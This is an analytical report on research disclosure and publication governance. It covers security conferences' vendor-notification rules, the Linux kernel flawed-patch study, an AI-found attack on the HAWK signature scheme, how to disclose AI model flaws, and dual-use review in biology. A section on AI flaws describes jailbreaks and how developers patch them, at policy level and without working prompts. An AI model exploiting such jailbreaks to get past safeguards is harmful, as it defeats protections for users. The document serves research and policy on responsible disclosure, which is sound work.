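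For the 2027 conference, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. But USENIX cites the 2026 guidelines only for examples and resources, so the duty to report a flaw before submission is now less explicit.

Reviewers at both S&P and USENIX are the first to check papers for ethical problems. S&P sends flagged papers to a research ethics committee drawn from its own reviewers, and USENIX also lists an ethics committee for 2027. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, found from interviews and conference documents that such committees can only recommend rejection to the programme chairs, who make the decision.

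None of these people can easily confirm that a report was sent. S&P tells authors to leave out full CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers of known flaws, because a reviewer could use them to identify the authors. Reviewers therefore have to take the authors' word that they sent a report. Giving the chairs a copy would solve the problem, but neither conference's rules mention this.

Both conferences have rejected papers over ethics rules, but mostly for missing paperwork. USENIX first required an ethics section in 2025, and Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20% of submissions in that year's first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. The chairs counted 245 administrative rejections for breaking any submission rule in the first cycle and 105 in the second, so authors seem to have learned the rules quickly. Neither conference appears to have published how many papers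 it has rejected because the authors failed to warn a vendor.

Some of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. USENIX's retreat may reflect similar doubts. USENIX expects most papers to need only a limited ethical analysis and wants to save serious effort for new or substantial risks.

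Conferences can also help authors who need more time. On request, USENIX will hold back an accepted paper until the first day of the symposium. A paper from the first 2027 cycle could be held back for almost seven months, from the final version in January to publication in August. USENIX also lets authors withhold code that attackers could use, provided they explain why.

But both conferences let authors post a preprint during review. An author could put the paper on arXiv in the week of submission and tell the vendor just before S&P's rebuttal deadline, without missing any date in the rules. Reviewers could still object, because S&P expects authors to avoid "gratuitous harm" to users, but the flaw would already be public.

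### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

S&P built much of its current ethics process after a case in which researchers created the risk themselves. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota were studying whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software through small changes that looked helpful. Patches for the study went to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, under false identities, according to the timeline that Machek (2021) quoted on the developers' mailing list. The developers did not know they were part of an experiment.

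Five patches were sent from two anonymous email accounts. IEEE S&P (2021) later explained that three contained bugs and that the kernel developers rejected all three, though not necessarily because of the bugs. The developers accepted another patch, which was valid. The remaining patch was unrelated to the study and was sent from one of the two accounts by accident.

S&P's four reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up on it. Because all four recommended acceptance, the committee never discussed the paper at its online meeting.

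People began complaining in November 2020, when the authors posted the abstract on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues wrote to the conference asking it to reconsider. They worried that automated systems might copy a bad patch into other versions of Linux without the later correction. The chairs told the authors to ask their university's review board whether the study counted as research on people. The board decided it didn't, and S&P kept the paper. The chairs later called this a mistake, because the authors should have gone to the board before the experiment. They also found that the board had received too little detail.

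The kernel developers acted much faster. In April 2021 the same group submitted patches from another project, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they continued the earlier one. He announced that he would "have to ban all future contributions" from the university, as Tom's Hardware reported, and remove its earlier ones. The university's computer science department confirmed the ban and suspended the research in its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (21 April 2021).

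The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, asked for the paper's withdrawal and a full account of the patches, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. They wrote that they had been wrong to study the developers and waste their effort without permission, and that they didn't want the paper to become a model for others. S&P's chairs had been planning a vote on retracting it.

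The paper stayed in the programme for five months despite complaints to the conference, but it was gone five days after the kernel project's ban. The kernel project had far more leverage than the conference because it had no close substitute. A computer scientist can submit a paper rejected by S&P to USENIX, but a university that wants its code in Linux needs the Linux maintainers to accept it.

The ban was also a blunt penalty that covered a whole university, and the foundation's technical advisory board said a day later that the April patches appeared to have been sent in good faith. Developers then had to recheck 435 of the university's contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. More than 80 people helped, and Kroah-Hartman eventually reversed 37 patches, according to the same outlet's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes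 37 Patches From Banned University*. If all 37 came from that review, over 90% of the contributions were kept.

S&P responded by planning a standing ethics committee, a checkbox for reviewers to flag concerns, and a stronger ethics section in its call for papers. The 2021 plan let the committee reject a paper whatever its technical merit, but under the 2027 rules it may only suggest rejection to the chairs. The kernel's advisory board proposed a guide to good practice for researchers who work with kernel developers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

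### The attack on HAWK

A case from this summer went much more smoothly, with no conference involved. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch national research institute, meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard to be selected by the standards agency NIST. Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, as they reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

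| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic shares the attack with HAWK's designers |
| Before publication | Anthropic consults academics, and sends advance copies to US government and industry partners |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes, and the news goes to NIST's public mailing list at the same time |
| 29 July | The designers withdraw HAWK |
| August | Leiden University publishes its own account |

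PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) gives the date of the withdrawal. Anthropic gives only the month it told the designers, so they had between 28 and 57 days' notice, closer to CERT/CC's deadline than to Project Zero's.

Confirming the result was the slow part. The model run cost about $100,000, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, according to The Hacker News (2026), and people spent several hundred hours checking it. A vendor that receives many AI-generated reports would have to do the same work without having chosen to. Finders who check a claim before sending it therefore save the vendor a lot of work, and a conference or coordinator could reasonably require them to do so.

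The case was easy in most other respects. The designers were obviously the right people to tell. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental, and Anthropic found no effect on systems in use, so no users were waiting for a fix. The designers also had little to gain by resisting, since a standards agency was unlikely to choose a scheme with a published attack against it.

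The advance copies would have been more contentious if people had been relying on HAWK. Anyone who learns of a flaw early can prepare for it or exploit it, and a government may want to do both. This is why, under the usual procedure, few people are told early.

### Flaws in AI models

Maintainers can fix a bug in the software that loads a model as they would any other security flaw. A flaw in the model's own behaviour is harder to handle. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

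| Where the flaw is | Whom to tell | What a repair does |
|---|---|---|
| Software that loads models | Its maintainers | Protects everyone who updates |
| One model on its developer's servers | The developer | Reaches all users at once, but may be partial |
| Several developers' models | Each developer, or a coordinator | Arrives at different times for different models |
| An open-weight model | The developer, and perhaps hubs and those who made modified copies | Covers new downloads, while old copies stay the same |

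Even in the second row, it can be hard to tell when a repair is finished. A developer may block the reported wording and find that a slightly different one still works. Project Zero's extra 30 days start when a repair becomes available, but a jailbreak may never have such a date. The finder and the developer would instead need to agree on a measure, such as how often a set of related attempts succeeds.

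When a flaw affects several developers, the finder has to choose how many of them to warn. If the finder tells only one, the others are exposed on publication day, but every extra recipient could leak the details. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them (an invented figure), the formula given earlier puts the overall chance of a leak at about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with 50. The slowest developer also delays everyone else, unless the finder enforces a common deadline. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, and USENIX's guidelines suggest using a coordinating body then.

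Open-weight models are the hardest case, because releasing a corrected version does not change existing copies. A waiting period helps only the users who hear about the new version and switch to it. If nobody can repair the flaw, waiting mainly keeps users from learning that they should stop relying on the model.

If a flaw cannot be repaired, limiting what the finder publishes would make more sense than delaying publication. A paper could describe the weakness and report how often it appeared, but leave out the inputs that trigger it indefinitely. Other researchers would find the result harder to check, although a conference could give its reviewers the full material in confidence, as USENIX's rules already allow.

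Someone who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, and one company built the chatbot, another trained the underlying model and a third runs it. Any of them might be able to reduce the danger, and each could plausibly refer the finder to one of the others. AI Forensics faced a simpler version of this problem when it sent Hugging Face its findings on undressing tools before publication. Hugging Face could act on the demos but had not built the models.

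### Reporting channels and legal protection

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI version of coordinated disclosure in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope, modelled on the bug bounties that pay people for finding security flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models.

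The third part directly addresses shared flaws and unclear recipients, and a standard form would make reports easier to confirm. Authors could also submit the form and the date of receipt for a conference to check. But the proposal can't make an uninterested developer repair a flaw. Whether the developer does so still depends on *t* × *D*, and *D* may be small for a company that gave its model away and has no customers to lose.

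Existing reporting channels grew out of computer security and don't always accept reports about a model's behaviour. When OpenAI started its public bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects, and paid for them. An invitation-only programme is less useful to an outsider who finds a flaw by chance.

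Legal protection matters because a threat to publish a flaw is credible only if the person who found it isn't afraid to publish. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It is also less clear that "security research" includes testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

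HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a French law that protects people who report flaws in good faith, provided they report only to the national cybersecurity agency. On that description, a researcher who warned five AI developers directly could lose the protection. The map also lists an EU law that will require makers of digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027. This requirement gives people who find flaws somewhere to report them, but doesn't by itself protect those people.

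### Machine learning conferences

No large machine learning conference appears to make prior notice a firm condition of acceptance. NeurIPS comes closest because its Code of Ethics includes a line on disclosure procedures, but a breach would normally lead only to ethics review.

USENIX Security accepted papers on jailbreaks and similar attacks in 2026, so its rule on early reporting applied to AI developers as much as to software companies. It also desk-rejects machine learning papers that have too little to do with the security of wider systems, so some authors have to submit elsewhere. Others can choose to. A team that has found a jailbreak and told nobody can avoid the reporting rule by submitting to a machine learning conference, where the paper may well reach more of the people who work on such models.

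NeurIPS or ICML could close most of that gap by requiring authors to report flaws by the rebuttal deadline, as S&P does, and asking for a copy of the report. Authors would have several extra weeks to find the right recipient, and a team that tried and failed could explain whom it contacted. For open-weight models, the conference would also need to decide what authors should leave out of the paper, because the developer may have no fix to offer by any deadline.

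## Misuse review in biology publishing

Biology journals were deciding what to leave out of risky papers well before AI conferences had to. They have expert reviewers and lists of dangerous pathogens to check against, and public funders pay for much of the work they publish. Even so, journals are known to have refused only a handful of papers because someone might misuse them.

### The 2003 statement

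In January 2003, editors, scientists and US officials met in Washington to discuss whether published research could help terrorists. Somebody had sent anthrax through the US post in 2001, and critics worried that recent papers on poxviruses might give attackers a "roadmap". The meeting led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), which listed 32 people, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, the paper should "be modified, or not be published".

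Nearly all of the group's members believed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, but they could not yet "capture it with lists or definitions". They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, which is often the detail a terrorist would want. Each journal had to work out its own process.

The editors may have had a motive besides public safety. Hagmann's *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* reported that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed regulation. The US government was considering new requirements at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The prospect of a law probably helped to create this voluntary norm.

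### How a microbiology publisher screens papers

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had pushed for the 2003 discussions, and its review process is unusually thorough. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its 16 journals look for dual-use research, which could help people who want to cause harm as well as legitimate scientists:

1. Software searches every manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a US government list.
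2. People also check the manuscript against a set of questions about possible misuse. ASM added such questions to its reviewers' form in 2007, according to Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*. If a reviewer ticks a box, the form alerts the editor, as Science Editor explains.
3. The editor-in-chief reviews any manuscript that either check has flagged.
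4. A committee may then discuss it. The members include people who serve or have served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on such research.

By February 2023, ASM had never rejected a manuscript over dual-use concerns or removed sensitive details from one, though it had published some alongside an editorial. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, journal editors have almost always published papers that raise these concerns in full, usually after asking the authors to say more about their safety and security measures. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS also mostly ask for additions.

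ASM is probably much better than a machine learning conference at noticing a risky paper, because its software checks every submission and its committee knows the subject. It's harder to tell whether ASM is strict enough. Perhaps no paper submitted to it deserved to be refused. But Harris (2016) argued in a statement to a National Academies committee that everyone who reviews such work has a conflict of interest, including editors, who tend to see restrictions as an attack on sharing results.

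### How many papers journals have refused

The available counts are small and cover different things:

| Journals or board | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASM's journals (16 in 2023) | Up to February 2023 | No papers refused or redacted |
| 127 editors, covering about 292 journals | Survey in 2011 | None had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone |
| 155 life-science journals, of 400 approached | Previous five years | 5.8%, or nine journals, had reviewed a dual-use paper |
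| One journal, whose editor spoke at a 2008 meeting | Not given | Two papers refused |
| *Journal of Infectious Diseases* | 2013 | Two papers published without sequence data |
| NSABB | 2005 to 2012 | Six papers reviewed, with initial advice to redact two |

Nightingale describes the two refusals in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, a letter responding to ASM's editorial. One paper concerned a way to confuse tests for smallpox. Its author would not change it enough to satisfy the editor, and another journal later published it. The other paper modelled anthrax attacks. Harris knew of no further refusals between the NSABB's creation and 2016.

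None of these counts comes with the total number of papers that journals screened. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) points out that nobody collects figures across journals on papers rejected or changed over dual-use concerns. The NSABB's six reviews could therefore mean that dangerous papers are rare or that journals fail to notice them.

There is some reason to suspect the second, because few journals have a procedure for looking for dual-use research. In the 2011 survey, 11 of the 127 editors said their journal had a written policy on it, and nine in ten journals without one had no plans to write one. Yet nearly 75% of the editors agreed they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity. The survey of 155 journals found that 7.7% had policies, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor in that survey had handled dual-use papers without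 having heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy would involve two methods of peer review.

### Risky papers that journals reject for weak science

In 2010 an NSABB working group looked at how journals handled these papers. It described its results as anecdotal, but they show how much practice varied. At *Nature*, editors checked papers themselves and didn't ask authors or reviewers to identify problems. *Science* required both authors and reviewers to alert the editors. Neither publisher applied its policy to all of its other journals. A Canadian government publisher with 17 journals left the assessment to its editors and gave few details of how they should do it.

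NSABB (2010) also found that no journal had a policy for manuscripts that raised dual-use concerns but failed on scientific merit. Suppose a reviewer notices that a paper could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous and that its statistics are poor. The editor can reject it for the statistics without deciding what to do about the danger. The authors can then correct the statistics and submit to a journal that doesn't screen for misuse.

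An editor could reduce this risk by telling the authors about the security concern and asking them to disclose it, in confidence, to the next journal. Nishi and colleagues suggested much the same for AI papers with ethics flags. The next editor would still need to know how to handle the warning, which is one reason for a common policy. ASM argued in 2023 that such policies should apply across the publishing industry and offered its own as a model.

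### The botulinum papers

In 2013 California's health department discovered what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most dangerous poisons known. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery after the researchers agreed to leave out the genetic sequence.

This is probably the clearest case of successful redaction. The sensitive part was easy to separate from the rest, the researchers cooperated, and doctors could still learn that the toxin existed. Later work showed that available antitoxins could block it, which removed the main reason for secrecy.

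But withholding data makes it harder for others to discover such a mistake. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2014), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, describe a conflict between the benefits of free access to data and the need to prevent misuse. A journal could ease the conflict by setting a date to reconsider each redaction and by giving the data to a few laboratories that could test possible treatments in the meantime.

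### The H5N1 bird flu papers

The most famous dispute began in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely passed between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects but didn't realise the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their papers, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

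The NSABB reviewed the papers in October. On 20 December it announced its advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before advised against publishing part of a paper. The US health department endorsed the advice but had no power to enforce it.

In 2005, the NSABB supported publishing a paper on the 1918 influenza virus but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* published it without making them. The journal's editor wrote that officials could advise but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper", according to the National Academies. This time, both journals agreed to wait.

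On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 39 other researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work on such viruses, to give governments time to discuss it. The pause lasted about a year. In February 2012, a small group of experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) disagreed with the NSABB and recommended full publication. NIH then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers.

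The NSABB reversed its advice on 30 March. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for the revised version of Fouchier's. They cited the revisions, unpublished information about how the disease spreads, and a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the data posed no immediate threat to public health or national security and might help monitor the virus.

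Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH in a letter on 12 April. According to Richards in *Flu Review Criticized*, he had voted to publish one of the papers but was worried about the other. Tu reports in *Between Publishing and Perishing?* that a board member accused NIH of choosing speakers and briefings that favoured publication. NIH managed the board and had also paid for the research, so it had a conflict of interest even if its choices were reasonable.

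The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish, because Dutch law controls the export of some knowledge as well as physical goods. The government normally exempts basic research but refused to do so here. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without a licence. He first said he would ignore the requirement, then applied and received one. The licence requirement was the only threat in the affair that could have legally stopped him from publishing, and it delayed his paper without changing it.

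*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. The journal's editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers.

Two of the world's most prestigious journals held back papers for months with their authors' cooperation, and then published them. The problem was that experts who knew the subject well disagreed about whether publication would do more harm than good, not that the authors could go elsewhere or that nobody had noticed the risk. The same board gave opposite advice within four months. Ethics reviewers at AI conferences have less time and less expertise, so they are unlikely to agree more often.

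### Why restricted circulation failed

The NSABB originally proposed a compromise in which the public would see a shortened paper and scientists with a good reason would get the full details. No secure system for sharing those details existed. The board urged the US government to set one up, but the government didn't do so in time.

US policy was part of the difficulty. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should either leave the results of fundamental research open or classify them. Classification was impractical for experiments already carried out in ordinary laboratories. If a funder required its approval before publication, the work might no longer count as fundamental research, and export controls could apply. A professor might then need a licence to discuss the results with a foreign student in the same laboratory.

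The plan could also have damaged cooperation between countries. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries provide samples of dangerous flu viruses in return for a share of the benefits from research. The WHO group feared that some countries would stop sending samples if they could not see the results.

Even with a legal route, somebody would have had to decide who qualified. Tu expected that hundreds of scientists would need access, and pointed out that a skilled attacker might look legitimate. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 had come from a scientist who had spent decades working on anthrax in US government laboratories. Approved recipients might also leak the details. If there were 300 recipients and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them (invented figures), the formula used earlier for leaked models gives about a 26% chance of at least one leak. If each had a 1% chance,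 it gives about 95%.

By then, many scientists outside the two teams knew about the methods and results. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted to end such research, called controls on publication "utterly futile".

Restricted access may still be possible despite these obstacles. Several countries, including the US, Britain and Denmark, already vet people who want to work with dangerous pathogens, and Harris suggested learning from them. She also defended export licences as an orderly way to decide who should receive redacted details. But governments would have to agree on the rules before the next dispute, because it is very hard to design an international access system while journals are waiting to publish.

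### Horsepox and the second journal

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's account of synthesising horsepox, a relative of smallpox, after other journals had turned the paper down. Critics worried that the work could make it easier to recreate smallpox, which had been eradicated decades earlier. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists it with the H5N1 and 1918 influenza papers among the controversial cases in which reviewers eventually decided in favour of publication.

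The earlier refusals may have delayed the paper and denied its authors some prestige. But they did little for security once *PLOS ONE* published it, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could read it there just as easily. The paper on smallpox tests that Nightingale described had also found another publisher.

If journals decide independently, even strict ones can't keep a paper out of print for long. If each journal has an 80% chance of refusing a paper, the formula given earlier for copies of a deleted model gives authors a 67% chance of finding a publisher within five attempts. With a 95% chance of refusal, they still have a 23% chance. The most permissive journal therefore largely decides what becomes public, and a journal that tightens its rules alone may mainly lose papers to its rivals.

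A refusal can still be useful if it leads to more than another submission. For example, the first journal could alert the authors' institution, or the authors might remove a detail before resubmitting. Refusing a paper also lets editors avoid taking part in something they consider wrong, though this is different from preventing harm.

### Acting before publication

Publication comes late in a project, after researchers have spent the money, made the dangerous material and probably told colleagues about it. Before the NSABB existed, an influential National Research Council report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, had warned about this and recommended looking for risks at the earliest stages, with review at publication as an extra layer of protection. In 2017 the National Academies added that scientists depend on publications for their careers, which gives everyone a strong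 reason not to impose restrictions at publication.

At the 2008 meeting Nightingale described, editors were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and wanted someone to vet risky work from the start. Three large British funders had already begun reviewing grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, although *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little was made public about how such assessments worked.

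It is often unclear who is responsible for reviewing biology research for potential misuse. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) drew on eight case studies and interviews with 12 further organisations that fund, conduct, support or publish biology. It found this confusion both within organisations and between them as a project moved from funding to publication. Each organisation could reasonably assume that another had done the difficult part of the review.

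Harris reported a good way to connect the stages, in which editors would agree not to publish research that had bypassed required risk reviews or broken an agreed communication plan. An editor would then only need to check whether a review had taken place, instead of predicting what a terrorist might do with the paper. Refusals would be much more predictable, and authors would know about the requirement before starting work. The agreement would be less useful in countries without such reviews.

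### US rules on funding and institutions

After the H5N1 dispute began, the US government moved much of the checking to funders. Under a March 2012 policy, federal agencies had to review their own projects for dual-use research of concern (DURC), a category limited to seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. NIH found 785 projects that used the listed agents and classed ten of them (1.3%) as DURC. Seven of the ten involved influenza. For DURC projects, agencies had to agree on a plan to reduce the risks and could end funding if nothing else was enough. From 2015, universities and other institutions also had to screen their own research.

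These rules were tied to federal funding, so they didn't cover institutions that received none for biology. The list also left out risky work on other organisms. A 2024 policy expanded the system, but the White House ordered a replacement in May 2025. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without one. Meanwhile, NIH issued notices on ending or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists these notices.

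The government finally released the new policy on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order. It replaces the 2024 rules, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the health department's emergency preparedness agency. Its main changes are:

- It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and restricts some research abroad.
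- It defines the banned work by seven outcomes, which include making an agent easier to transmit and recreating an extinct one, as Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains.
- It adds review and reporting requirements for all life-science research, including independent assessments of some projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).
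- It gives institutions that receive federal money more duties to certify and monitor their work, as described in Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centred on the possible consequences of research. This should catch dangerous work on unlisted organisms, but a list is easier to apply. A university can search its projects for "anthrax" in seconds. Judging whether an experiment might increase transmission takes expertise, so reviewers may disagree more often.

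In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts criticize the ban, arguing that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Researchers who lose federal support could look for private or foreign money, but many projects would end. A funder's refusal therefore harms most scientists far more than a journal's does.

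The policy is much less strict about AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including research done entirely on computers, but that the policy does not ban such work outright.

### RAND's framework for disclosure decisions

The research organisation RAND designed a process for its own biosecurity projects, many of which don't involve the pathogens on government lists. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, propose assessing a project before, during and after the work:

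1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form on whether the project could produce information that someone might use to cause harm. This usually takes less than half an hour.
2. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through, the researcher answers more detailed questions about the likelihood of misuse and its consequences.
3. At the end, the researcher repeats both parts, in case the project produced something unexpected.

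RAND assesses a project's risk by scoring probability and impact, each on a five-point scale. A grid combines the two scores to place the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Most work can proceed normally, but RAND may withhold a riskier project's methods or data and, in rare cases, stop the project. Managers and an independent review body help make the decision.

Misuse review is most useful early, when a researcher can still change the plan with little work. If one version of a study would produce a dangerous dataset and another would answer nearly the same question without it, it's much easier to choose the second before anyone has collected the data. Later reviews matter because researchers can't always foresee what they will find.

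The form's weak point is its first question, because a researcher who answers that the project will produce no hazardous information can skip the rest, much as an author can write "N/A" on a conference checklist. Managers still review the answer, but they may know less about the work than the researcher does. The numbers could also look more precise than they are, since nobody has good data on how often terrorists use published research. Atanda and colleagues cite one case, in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme after reading Western scientific publications, though the programme never led to an attack.

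The framework could suit an AI laboratory fairly well, because RAND wrote it for information rather than physical materials, and partly with AI in biology in mind. Organisations without an independent reviewer would get much less from it.

### Biology and AI on the four conditions

Biologists can submit risky work to any of hundreds of journals, and no single journal handles most of it. Machine learning publishing is more concentrated, with a few leading conferences, one main preprint server and one dominant model hub. But biology has large public funders, which see many projects before they begin. AI has no real equivalent, because the companies with the most capable models mostly pay for their own research. A public funder could set conditions for academics who study attacks on AI systems, but it would have little influence over OpenAI or Google.

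Dangerous work is usually easier to detect in biology than in AI. A biologist who works with a dangerous virus usually needs a suitable laboratory, an employer and the virus itself, all of which leave records. Safety staff can inspect the building, and some countries license the pathogens. Someone who removes a model's safeguards may need only a downloaded copy and a rented computer. Biologists can search papers for the names of pathogens, but AI has no comparable list of dangerous techniques.

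Even in biology, software finds many more possible problems than experts have confirmed. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search picked out 2,361, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1 then screened the 1,000 most recent of these and flagged 232 for at least one kind of concern, including 114 under the DURC criteria.

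The 232 flagged papers should not all be counted as dangerous. Many of the studies had legitimate public health aims, no large group of experts checked the results, and none of the 17 criteria reached the usual standard for reliable agreement between repeated runs. Still, a small team of specialists could probably give flagged papers a second look. If the same share of the other keyword matches raised a flag, there would be about 550 flagged preprints over two years, or roughly five a week, far below the hypothetical 850 a month estimated earlier for arXiv.

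Biologists and academic AI researchers both need publications, so a journal or conference can hurt either group by rejecting their papers. A funder can do more, since it can stop an experiment by refusing to pay for it. AI companies, however, can publish on their own websites and earn money from a model without a paper.

Authors in both biology and AI can try another venue or post a preprint. Biologists have somewhat fewer easy choices, because bioRxiv and medRxiv screen for harm while arXiv has no explicit test for it. However, Sharma and colleagues note that a preprint can let researchers bypass a journal's stricter review, and that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern.

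The fields differ most in what someone can do with the published work. A biology paper is at most a set of instructions, and a reader who wanted to misuse it would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Leaving out a crucial detail can add to those obstacles if the detail is hard to rediscover. Secrecy becomes less useful as other laboratories reach the same result, or as AI models get better at explaining technical work to untrained people.

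In AI, the effectiveness of withholding information depends heavily on what is withheld. If a paper describes a new attack on chatbots but omits the exact wording, a competent reader may be able to recreate the attack in an afternoon. Withholding a large model's weights is far more effective, because rebuilding the model could cost millions of dollars. But once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can use them immediately, whereas the reader of a biology paper still has practical work to do. AI developers therefore have more to gain from careful decisions about releasing weights than from redacting papers, and a review modelled on biology's should take place before the weights are uploaded.

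## Law, payment companies, governments and owners behind the gates

Biology editors agreed on their 2003 statement partly because the US government was considering rules of its own. AI venues, too, sometimes change what they enforce because somebody outside can hurt them. The inequality given earlier for software vendors also describes their position. A venue changes a rule when

*t* × *D* > *c*

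where *D* is the damage an outsider could do to the venue, *t* is the chance that the outsider will do it, and *c* is what the change would cost. Regulators, card companies, foreign governments and a new owner can all put pressure on a hub, but preventing harm to the public is only one of the things they want.

### The EU ban on undressing tools

An EU ban on AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It was a late addition to a bill meant to simplify the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations. Köver (2026),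 in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, recalls that early in the year people had used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make large numbers of sexualised fakes, including some of children.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider, which roughly means whoever develops a system and releases it, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

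- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case matters more for hubs because it covers general-purpose image editors. Seven of the nine highly ranked image-editing demos that AI Forensics tested digitally undressed a person when simply asked to, so it would be hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Whether such an editor is legal in the EU therefore depends mostly on its safeguards.

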